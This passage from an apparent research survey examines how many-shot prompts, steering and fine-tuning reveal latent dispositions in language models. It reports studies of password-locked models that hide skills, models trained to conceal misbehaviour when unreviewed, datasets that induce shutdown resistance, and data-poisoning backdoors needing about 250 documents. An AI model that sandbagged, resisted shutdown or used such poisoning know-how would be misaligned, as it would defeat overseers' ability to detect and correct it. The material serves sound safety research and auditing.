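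Even after all these checks, testing a vector on ordinary prompts might not reveal a disposition that appears only in particular circumstances, like the one Kane and colleagues linked to unreviewed answers. A search for such a disposition should therefore include prompts that describe the suspected circumstances.

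## What do many-shot prompts reveal about how likely a behavior was beforehand?

A researcher who suspects a model very occasionally gives callous answers could fill the prompt with callous answers and count how many it takes before the model gives one too. If the model treats each example as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing, Bayes' theorem links that number to how likely callous answers were beforehand. The number is only a rough measure of that likelihood, though, because it also depends on how much the model learns from each example.

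### Examples as evidence

On the Bayesian reading, pretraining gives a model a set of latent concepts, such as a callous speaker and an ordinary one, along with expectations about what each would write. The prompt shifts probability among these concepts. Suppose the prior odds of the callous speaker are 1 to 1,000, and that speaker is three times as likely as the ordinary one to give a callous answer. Each callous answer in the prompt then triples the odds, which reach 729 to 1,000 after six examples and 2,187 to 1,000 after seven.

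The log-odds of the callous speaker start at −6.9 and rise by 1.1 with each example, so the speaker's probability follows a logistic curve. The starting point reflects the prior odds, while the steepness reflects how sharply the model distinguishes the two speakers, and therefore how well it represents the callous one. If each example multiplied the odds by ten, a model with prior odds of one in a million would need only six examples to reach even odds.

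*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives this reading some theoretical support, though some of its results cover only a simplified kind of transformer. It splits the error of a model that learns from examples into the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have and the gap between that predictor and the model. The uncertainty does not depend on the model, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. So part of the rise in a many-shot curve may occur because more examples make the task clearer, which would help any good predictor.

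### A formula for the next example

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the whole curve. Suppose the model considers several possible tasks. Task m has prior probability ρ_m, and it gives each example in the prompt the probability P_m. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that all the examples are identical. After n examples, Bayes' theorem gives task m a weight of ρ_m × P_m^n. The model predicts the next example by averaging the tasks' probabilities with these weights:

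p(next example) = (sum of ρ_m × P_m^(n+1)) / (sum of ρ_m × P_m^n).

The practical version has only two groups, the true task (+) and everything else (−). It also includes an efficiency, K, because real examples contain many tokens and some are more informative than others:

p = (ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)).

The log-odds of the true task are then ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn × ln(P₊/P₋), which is linear in n. The probability of the next example levels off at P₊, which may be well below 100%.

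At zero examples, the formula gives the curve a height of ρ₊P₊ + ρ₋P₋, which is not the prior and can come almost entirely from the second term. Suppose P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.05 and K is 0.1. The curve starts at 5.1% if the prior is one in 1,000 and at 5.0% if it is one in 100,000, a difference few experiments could detect. The prior has a larger effect on how long the curve stays near 5%. The true task reaches even odds after about 24 examples in the first case and 40 in the second.

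### Models with known priors

Nobody knows the true priors of a commercial language model, so Arora and colleagues first trained small models on artificial text. Five random generators each supplied an equal share of the documents, so the true prior for each was one-fifth. The models had up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters, and those with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The priors estimated from their many-shot curves were noisy but roughly equal.

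Equal priors are a weak test of the method, however, because one that merely treated all five generators alike would give the same result. In a second, more informative experiment, the team fine-tuned the models on text from just one generator. Past a certain amount of training, the estimated prior shifted abruptly toward that generator, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior a good deal while leaving the models' knowledge of each generator mostly intact.

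Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one output over another, lowered the probabilities that the models gave to typical text from every generator, including the favored one. With enough of this training, none of the formulas fitted the curves well.

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others that have no Bayesian basis: a power law, a version of it that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The table gives each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

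| Law | Artificial text, whole curve | Artificial text, forecast from first 5% | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law was clearly best at forecasting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. This would be its most useful property for safety work, because a researcher could test short prompts and predict the effect of long ones. But when the team fitted the laws to the first 10% of each curve, the power law had a slightly lower average error. And a version of the Bayesian law closer to the original derivation, with many more free parameters, had the worst forecasts, with an error of 0.182.

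### Seven real models

The real models were instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered common sense, logical reasoning, three dark personality traits and harmful requests. All four laws fit the results about equally well, though the logistic curve had the lowest average error.

The averages combine tests with very different errors. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.008 to 0.11 on the personality questions and from 0.19 to 1.21 on harmful requests. An error of 1 means the typical miss is as large as the average probability. The other laws did similarly badly on harmful requests, so the estimated priors are least trustworthy for the behavior that matters most.

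Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, but they do not claim that language models are Bayesian, since other laws fit just as well. If a model isn't Bayesian, the prior ρ₊ is still a convenient summary of the curve, but it needn't correspond to anything the model represented before it saw the examples.

### Before and after instruction tuning

The team also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version. Tuning lowered the estimated prior of harmful answers and of all three dark traits. But with enough examples, the probability of harmful answers still approached its maximum, so tuning delayed the behavior without removing it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported something similar for harmful many-shot prompts, where further training moved the start of the curve but didn't change its exponent.

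Arora and colleagues go further and suggest that tuning merely changed the prior, leaving the model's knowledge of the behavior as it was. Their own estimates don't fit this neatly:

| Test | K, base | K, tuned | P₊, base | P₊, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
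| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

(The personality tests have two values of P₊ because the team fitted the trait and its opposite together.)

For the personality traits, K fell by more than half, while P₊ rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. For harmful requests, K rose and P₊ fell. The changes in K and P₊ could partly offset each other, because the evidence from each example depends on both K and the ratio of P₊ to P₋. A lower K alone therefore doesn't prove that the tuned model learned more slowly. The base model's performance also got worse in long prompts, which would distort its estimates. Still, it is safer to say that tuning lowered the prior without preventing the behavior than to say that it changed nothing else.

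### Adding steering to the examples

If steering and examples both act on the same log-odds, a researcher should be able to trade one for the other. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with the yes-or-no personality questions they had used for steering. Their model is

log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log of the prior odds. The constant a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence from the examples. (The logistic formula printed in the paper has some of its signs reversed, but this form, combined with the standard logistic curve, matches the results.)

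The exponent allows for diminishing returns. If every example added the same amount of evidence, N would appear without an exponent, as in the simple Bayesian calculation. Bigelow and colleagues instead assume that the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), which adds up to roughly N^(1−α) over N examples. With α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues took this discount from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who used it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to describe how networks learn during training. The discount is a correction that makes the theory match what language models do, and Bayes' theorem doesn't require it.

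Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log-odds are −6 + √N. The table shows the probability of the behavior without steering and with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

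The behavior reaches a probability of 50%, the crossover, at 36 examples without steering and at 16 with it. Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points when there are no examples and by 38 when there are 16. Near the crossover, a few more examples or a little steering can therefore greatly change how likely the behavior is.

The experiment's five personas were psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The matching answer was "yes" for half of each persona's 1,000 questions and "no" for the rest, so a model that always answered "yes" would match only half the time. The researchers used prompts with 0 to 128 examples, all matching the persona, and combined each length with 29 steering strengths. They averaged the results over 100 random prompts per combination, then fitted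 the four constants separately for each persona and model.

To test the fit, they repeatedly withheld two or three neighboring steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The same two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

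These numbers are impressive for a formula with four constants, and they are good evidence that the effects of steering and examples roughly add up in log-odds. They are weaker evidence about the curve for examples alone. Every round of the test included all the prompt lengths, so the formula never had to predict results for long prompts from results for short ones. Correlations also tend to be high when many probabilities are near 0 or 1, as they were here, because even a rough formula can get those right.

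The additivity also fails under strong steering. At the largest strengths, the probability of a matching answer drifted toward 50%, even with long prompts that would otherwise have made the persona nearly certain. The model could no longer use the evidence from the examples, although they were still in the prompt.

### Larger models and other behaviors

Bigelow and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-70B and again found a correlation of 0.98. This model began to match the personas after only a few examples, often sooner than the smaller models did. It may have been quicker to identify what the examples had in common, which would appear as a larger γ instead of a higher b. Its early matching is therefore not enough to show that it was more inclined to psychopathy beforehand.

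Comparisons between personas are ambiguous in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism needed more examples than the other traits before it became the more likely answer, and it also responded less to moderate steering. The researchers suggest that the model had a weaker signal for narcissism, which would make both the examples and the steering less effective. If so, the need for more examples is weak evidence about how likely narcissism was beforehand.

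They also had the model label the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped, a task no model should favor from the start. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, and the correlation was 0.96. For traits that models readily show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. A high starting probability leaves less room for the curve to rise, so these cases are harder to predict and provide weaker evidence about the theory.

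### Working back to the prior

Like the midpoint of a steering curve, a crossover point doesn't determine the prior by itself. In the worked example, b = −6 and γ = 1 gave a crossover at 36 examples. Using b = −3 and γ = 0.5 would give the same crossover, but with prior odds 20 times as high.

Measuring the curve at two points helps less than one might hope. Suppose a researcher finds log-odds of −2 at 16 examples and 2 at 64. Three different values of α would pass exactly through both points:

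| α | γ | b | Implied probability with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | −3.3 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | −11.7 | 0.0009% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 4,000. More points along the curve would narrow the range of α, but the curve bends most at small N, where rare behaviors are hardest to measure. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can avoid extrapolating by computing the log-odds at N = 0 directly from the logits. They are mainly tempted to extrapolate for long answers, where they can't do this and where a mistake in α is hardest to notice.

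The discount α may also partly reflect differences between prompts rather than how a model weighs evidence. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages over many prompts, and they note that it describes these averages better than the raw data. If some prompts bring out a persona after 5 examples and others only after 60, the average could show diminishing returns even if the log-odds rose linearly with the number of examples for each prompt.

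### Harmless facts and a harmful persona

Examples in a prompt can bring out a behavior that none of them shows. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and answers. After 5 to 10 facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve that fitted Bigelow and colleagues' model and reached its halfway point at about six facts.

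Six facts could be enough to elicit this persona even if the model was unlikely to adopt it beforehand, because each fact rules out almost everyone else. If the prior odds were one in a million and each fact multiplied them by ten, six facts would bring them to even. A distinctive biographical detail could easily multiply the odds by more than ten.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method with 15 historical characters and up to 32 facts. They asked the model about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, and found that it adopted the characters more fully as the number of facts grew.

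The curve for a character could stay flat even if the prior were not low. If a model learned almost nothing about a minor historical figure in pretraining, facts about that person couldn't point it toward a persona, however many the prompt contained. In the Bayesian formula, P₊ would hardly differ from P₋, so the curve would stay flat whatever the prior.

### Misalignment from examples alone

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. A prompt can produce similar behavior without training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. They presented the same advice either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as documents to consult.

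Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 31% of the questions after the finance examples and 32% after the sports examples. When the advice appeared as documents, the figures were below 1%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, so the model was not just repeating bad advice on related subjects. Human raters who did not know which condition each answer came from found a similar difference.

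This is a problem for any simple estimate of prior odds. Both conditions used the same words, so their effects should have been similar if only the content counted as evidence. A Bayesian can reply that the two prompts are evidence about different things. An assistant's earlier answers indicate how it is likely to answer next, whereas a quoted document mainly indicates what somebody else wrote. That is reasonable, but it means that the steepness of a many-shot curve depends on the prompt's format as well as on the model and the behavior.

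The results also varied between models. Grok 4.1 showed an 11-point gap with the finance examples, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. A model that refuses may have a very low prior for reckless answers, or it may have learned to recognize prompts of this kind, and the curve would be flat in both cases.

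In Gemini, the finance examples had the largest effect when there were two to eight of them. With more, refusals became more common and the effect weakened. Bigelow and colleagues' formula can't produce this decline, because more examples always raise the log-odds when γ is positive and α is below 1. A third concept might explain it, since the same examples could also be evidence that the prompt is an attack. If that evidence starts lower but grows faster, refusal would eventually overtake misalignment. This is speculative, but it would resemble what happens under steering when one favored word becomes more likely and is then overtaken by another.

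Curves can also rise and then fall for more ordinary reasons. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that the best number of examples for a task ranged from zero to eight across five models. Gemini Flash Lite's score rose from 0.886 with no examples to 0.922 with two, but was slightly lower with three, five or eight. The examples came at random from a varied pool, so some later ones may have been less helpful. A fall after the first few examples therefore does not by itself show that a model has detected something suspicious.

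### Does the model believe its own answers?

Bigelow and colleagues describe examples as changing a model's "belief" in a concept, by which they mean only that the model gives more probability to answers that fit the concept. Sturgeon and colleagues examined something closer to belief in the everyday sense. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations, then applied it to claims that historical figures would have accepted but that are now known to be false. Facts in the prompt shifted the probe's scores selectively toward the character's views, but the false claims still scored much like other falsehoods, even though the model could speak as the character.

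Models with emergent misalignment from training showed a much larger shift and were more likely to defend false claims when challenged. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that trained models gave the most harmful answers to questions that had been close to the training data in the original model's activations. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Personas created by prompts did not show this pattern.

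Both comparisons suggest caution about using many-shot prompting to predict the effects of fine-tuning, or vice versa. A model that adopts a harmful persona after very few examples may be good at recognizing which persona the prompt calls for, and that skill doesn't necessarily make it easier to misalign by fine-tuning.

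## If a few examples are enough, was the behavior already there?

Suppose fine-tuning on 20 short programs turns a model that only ever wrote broken code into a competent programmer. Twenty examples can't teach programming, so the model must already have known how, and the training must have changed only whether it used that knowledge. This argument is strong for complex skills but weaker for dispositions, because most dispositions require nothing that the model can't already do. A model that turns rude after training on 20 rude answers was therefore not necessarily close to being rude before.

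### Counting bits instead of examples

The number of examples is a crude measure of dose, since a long worked solution contains far more information than a "yes". Donoway and colleagues propose a finer measure, excess description length, which counts the bits of useful information that a model absorbs. The loss here is cross-entropy measured in bits, so giving the correct answer a probability of 50% is a loss of 1 bit, and 25% is 2 bits. The experimenter records the loss on each training example just before the model first trains on it, subtracts the finished model's average loss on new test examples, and adds up the differences:

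excess description length = sum over all training examples of (loss before the update − final test loss).

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice knows the answers to a list of questions, and Bob knows only the questions. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so expected answers take few bits and surprising ones take many. After each answer, both train their copies on it. Even with the finished model, each answer to a new question would take some bits. The excess is the number of bits Alice sent beyond what the same number of answers would take at that rate.

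Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per example and end at 0.2, so the probability of the correct answer rises from 25% to 87%. One model's loss drops suddenly after 5 examples and the other's after 1,000. The first absorbs 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits and the second 1,000 × 1.8 = 1,800 bits, though measuring their losses before training could not have distinguished them.

| Training examples | Fast model, total bits | Fast model, bits per example | Slow model, total bits | Slow model, bits per example |
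|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.009 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.0009 | 1,800 | 0.18 |

A low total suggests elicitation only if the model has improved. After 100 examples, the slow model's total is zero because it has learned nothing.

Donoway and colleagues predict that bits per example will fall steadily with more data when training elicits a capability, and will rise at first when training teaches one. The table fits this prediction, but only because it starts at 5 examples. With fewer than 5, the fast model would also have a total of zero, so its curve rises and falls too, but much earlier. So whether an experimenter sees the rise depends partly on the smallest dataset she tries. The total also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so comparisons between models need to use the same procedure.

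### What a low count can hide

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how the count behaves. In one, a single example settles which of many rules applies. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If "yes" is correct, that one example eliminates the other 1,023 rules. The learner had given "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the answer carried 10 bits. (The paper also suggests that a label can carry more information about the rule, on average, than its own entropy. That can't be right, since a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. Settling so much at once takes a surprising answer or a long one.)

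In a sense the winning rule was already there, because the learner could represent it. But the learner could also represent 1,023 other rules, and before it saw any examples it gave all 1,024 rules equal weight. Similarly, a model that becomes rude after one rude example might have become pompous just as quickly after one pompous example.

Learning the answer format can also look like elicitation. If a task requires "The answer is 7" and the model writes only "7", it will learn the wording from a few examples and its loss will drop sharply, even though its arithmetic has not improved. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

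When the training labels are random, the expected total is zero, because even if the model memorizes them, it can't predict new random labels any better. This makes shuffled labels a useful check. A clearly positive total means the data contained something learnable, but not necessarily that the model already knew it.

Rare behaviors barely affect the total. A rule that lowers the loss by one bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits. A model could therefore learn a dangerous response to one unusual kind of request while the total stayed low, unless the test set concentrated on such requests.

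### Elicitation and teaching in real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had a capability, a few bits from a single example could often bring out a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

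Comparing tasks this way requires judging which capabilities were latent. An experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarize avoids this problem by controlling what the model knew. The researchers first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information the target task required. The earlier teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, the total information fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

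An earlier paper by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), varied the number of trainable parameters instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, and a logistic curve fitted the relationship between parameter count and recovery. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 400 bytes, so most of the knowledge behind the improvement must have been in the model already, though some of the gap may have been due to format.

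Elicitation and teaching can overlap. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, a small dose was enough for models to learn much of a rule they had never trained on, because they already had the related knowledge.

### Skills behind a password

The inference is easiest to check when researchers have hidden the behavior themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about seven billion parameters to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning the models without the password.

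On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the skill, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorize. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits on average, so the number of examples needed partly reflects how much information each one contains.

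The weak model serves as a rough control. For the coding task it was Pythia-1B, which was still weak after the team had trained it on the strong model's solutions to a tenth of the problems, or nearly 400. This supports the view that a few demonstrations did not teach the larger models to code, although a model of equal size without the skill would have been a better comparison.

Fine-tuning could also underestimate a model's ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but leveled off below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on. An auditor might mistake that plateau for the models' limit. Fine-tuning on reference critiques of faulty code also fell well short, but the gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model itself.

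To train without demonstrations, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding skill, but it worked poorly on math when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at math that there were few correct answers to reward.

The dose also depends partly on how strongly the skill was locked. In a test on small models that apply simple functions to strings of digits, the researchers locked some models from the start of training and others only after they had learned the task. All of the models eventually unlocked, but those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data.

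The elicitation method also matters. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 follow-up, used models built to be harder to unlock and found that prompting could recover hidden multiple-choice skills but steering could not. Only fine-tuning recovered hidden coding skill in these models.

### Searching for hidden tendencies

Password-locked models hide a skill. The paired models of Kane and colleagues were able to behave well or badly, and hid only a tendency to misbehave when nobody would review their answers. Kane and colleagues call their method of exposing it limited-parameter fine-tuning, and divide the resulting behavior score by the score after unrestricted training. A high ratio suggests that the model needed little change. The method identified the hidden behavior in most of the comparisons:

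| Comparison | Successes |
|---|---|
| Model with a hidden behavior against its matched control | 5 of 5 |
| Model's own hidden behavior against the four behaviors hidden in other models | 4 of 5 |
| AuditBench model against ordinary Qwen3-14B | 7 of 7 |

The failure involved laziness, where a model stops partway through a list of tasks. All five models struggled to learn it with few trainable parameters, including the one that had it as a hidden behavior. Without a matched control, an auditor would probably have cleared that model. The researchers suspect that the list format made laziness harder to learn than the other behaviors, which all appeared in ordinary prose.

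AuditBench is a collection of models that other researchers gave hidden behaviors and then trained not to disclose them. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these models and kept the 7 that showed their behavior in more than half of their answers to trigger prompts and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The perfect result therefore applies to strong hidden behaviors, and weaker ones may be harder to find. Qwen3-14B also didn't have the extra training that created the AuditBench models, so some of the difference could come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behaviors. The five matched pairs don't have this problem.

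In the AuditBench tests, the training examples showed behaviors related to the hidden ones but not identical to them. One model had a hidden tendency to withhold help that might harm animals, and it quickly learned to push vegan food on people who had asked for meat recipes. This is useful for auditors, who can't be expected to guess a hidden behavior exactly. But an auditor who saw only the fast learning might conclude that the model had a hidden tendency to promote vegan food, when it had rarely done so before the training.

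Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behavior or reports one that isn't there. They tested only a few behaviors per model, so nobody knows how often an ordinary model would happen to learn a new behavior just as fast. The best fraction of parameters to train also varies, and was higher for the AuditBench models (10 to 20%) than for most of the matched pairs.

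### A behavior that none of the examples showed

Examples can bring out a behavior that appears in none of them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated traits. One character, Quanquer, is fascinated by quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. After training on the Quanquer documents, the models expressed no desire for conquest in 100 answers to questions about their goals.

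The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers that expressed only the first trait. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23 to 93% of responses. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents.

Even without fine-tuning, a system prompt of one or two sentences about the first trait brought out the second in 45 to 56% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses, averaged over three wordings. The rate was 0% in the model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

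| Character | First trait | Second trait | Second trait after a prompt about the first | Same prompt, no documents | Second trait after fine-tuning on a similar first trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 56% | 0% | 0–9% |
| Quanquer | Loves quantum computing | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Urges users to give up their friends | 45% | 0% | 0–4% |

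The last column comes from fine-tuning on traits such as a love of eagles or chemistry. An auditor who chose chemistry would have found little sign of the plan for conquest, even with 1,000 examples. The number of examples mattered less than whether they pointed to the right character.

These experiments are unusually good evidence of something latent, because the prompts and fine-tuning examples were not about the second trait and so could hardly have taught it. The documents had created a link between the two traits. The instructions for writing them stated this link outright, for instance by calling a preference for owls and acacia trees a marker of Acaciawl. A model could use its own expressed love of owls as evidence that it is Acaciawl, much as biographical facts in a prompt can point to a particular person. It is less clear that the model had any inclination toward acacia trees before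 it expressed a love of owls.

The links can also form chains. In another version, one set of documents paired owls with acacia trees, and a second set paired acacia trees with the city of Gumi. After fine-tuning on owls alone, the model named Gumi as its favorite city in every response. No document mentioned owls and Gumi together, so someone searching the training data for the source of that preference could easily miss it.

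Sometimes a few examples are enough more because of the dataset than because of the model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to find datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that bring out an unexpected behavior, such as resisting shutdown. They collected 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors. Machine learning researchers who read some of the datasets predicted a resulting behavior in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The searches selected datasets for their effect on one small model, but many also worked on other models. If a small dose works on many models, it is poor evidence of a special disposition in any one of them.

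### Why a small dose means less for a disposition

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to perform the task well. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability. This definition doesn't work for dispositions, which concern how readily a model does something when nobody has asked. Almost any capable model can write a cruel reply on request, so it possesses the capability for cruelty, but that doesn't show how readily it would be cruel unasked.

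Training has to supply far more information to teach a skill than to change a preference. Learning to program from nothing takes an enormous number of bits, so a model that can program after a few examples must have had most of the skill already. But if a model names the owl as its favorite animal once in 100 answers, an ideal learner would need only about 7 bits to make the owl its usual answer. If the model names the owl once in a million answers, about 20 bits would be enough. One or two informative examples could supply either amount, even though the first model was 10,000 times as likely to name the owl beforehand.

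Real training is less efficient than this, so there can still be measurable differences. Gemma could already write Greek and express distress, but Kane and colleagues had to train more of its parameters to make it answer English questions in Greek than to make it express distress. This difference in dose could reflect a difference in tendency, unless answering in Greek is a harder habit to learn.

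A small dose can also create a new disposition, as when a few poisoned documents teach a model to react to a secret trigger. The size of the dose is therefore weak evidence of a latent disposition unless it is compared with the dose needed in another model, ideally one that had the same training except for the suspected behavior. Auditors of commercial models rarely have one. The closest substitute may be to test an earlier version of the same model, along with several other behaviors that are equally hard to teach ordinary models.

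## Why can the same number of poisoned documents affect small and large models?

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to teach it a behavior its developers did not intend. The behavior is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers can measure the dose as the poisoned share of the training data or as the number of poisoned documents. These measures are proportional in a dataset of fixed size, but developers usually train larger models on more data, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share. A model trained on 20 times as much text should need 20 times as many poisoned documents if the share determines the effect, but the same number if the number does.

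Earlier studies mostly reported the share of training data that was poisoned. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data could implant several kinds of backdoor. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents was constant too, and their results couldn't show whether the share or the number mattered.

### From 600 million to 13 billion parameters

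Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two measures. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They used three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

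| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were too few to install the backdoor. The number needed therefore lies between 100 and 250. A slightly different cut-off for damage would hardly change this result, because the rise with 250 documents was so far above 50.

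The effect also appeared at a similar point in training. Halfway through, every model had seen about half of its poisoned documents, but the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 500 documents, the results for different sizes overlapped throughout training, so the number of poisoned documents seen so far predicted the response well.

However, the larger models in this series were also trained on more clean data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

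### Varying the clean data alone

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments on a single model. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate whenever the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. When a training batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, even the number of examples measures the dose only approximately.

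In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An automated search for a simple formula produced

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Taking logarithms shows why n matters so little. The negative logarithm of the success rate is about 0.15 + 0.86^β × ln n. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the second term by 14%, while a tenfold larger dataset adds only 2.3 to ln n. The formula gives these doses for a success rate of 50%:

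| Dataset size | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. They taught the language switch to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their formula for that model gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, although the experiments needed 50 to 90. The experiments still support the main point, because the 50-to-90 range covered datasets of all three sizes.

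The required number depended on the training procedure. With the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### A new link between old parts

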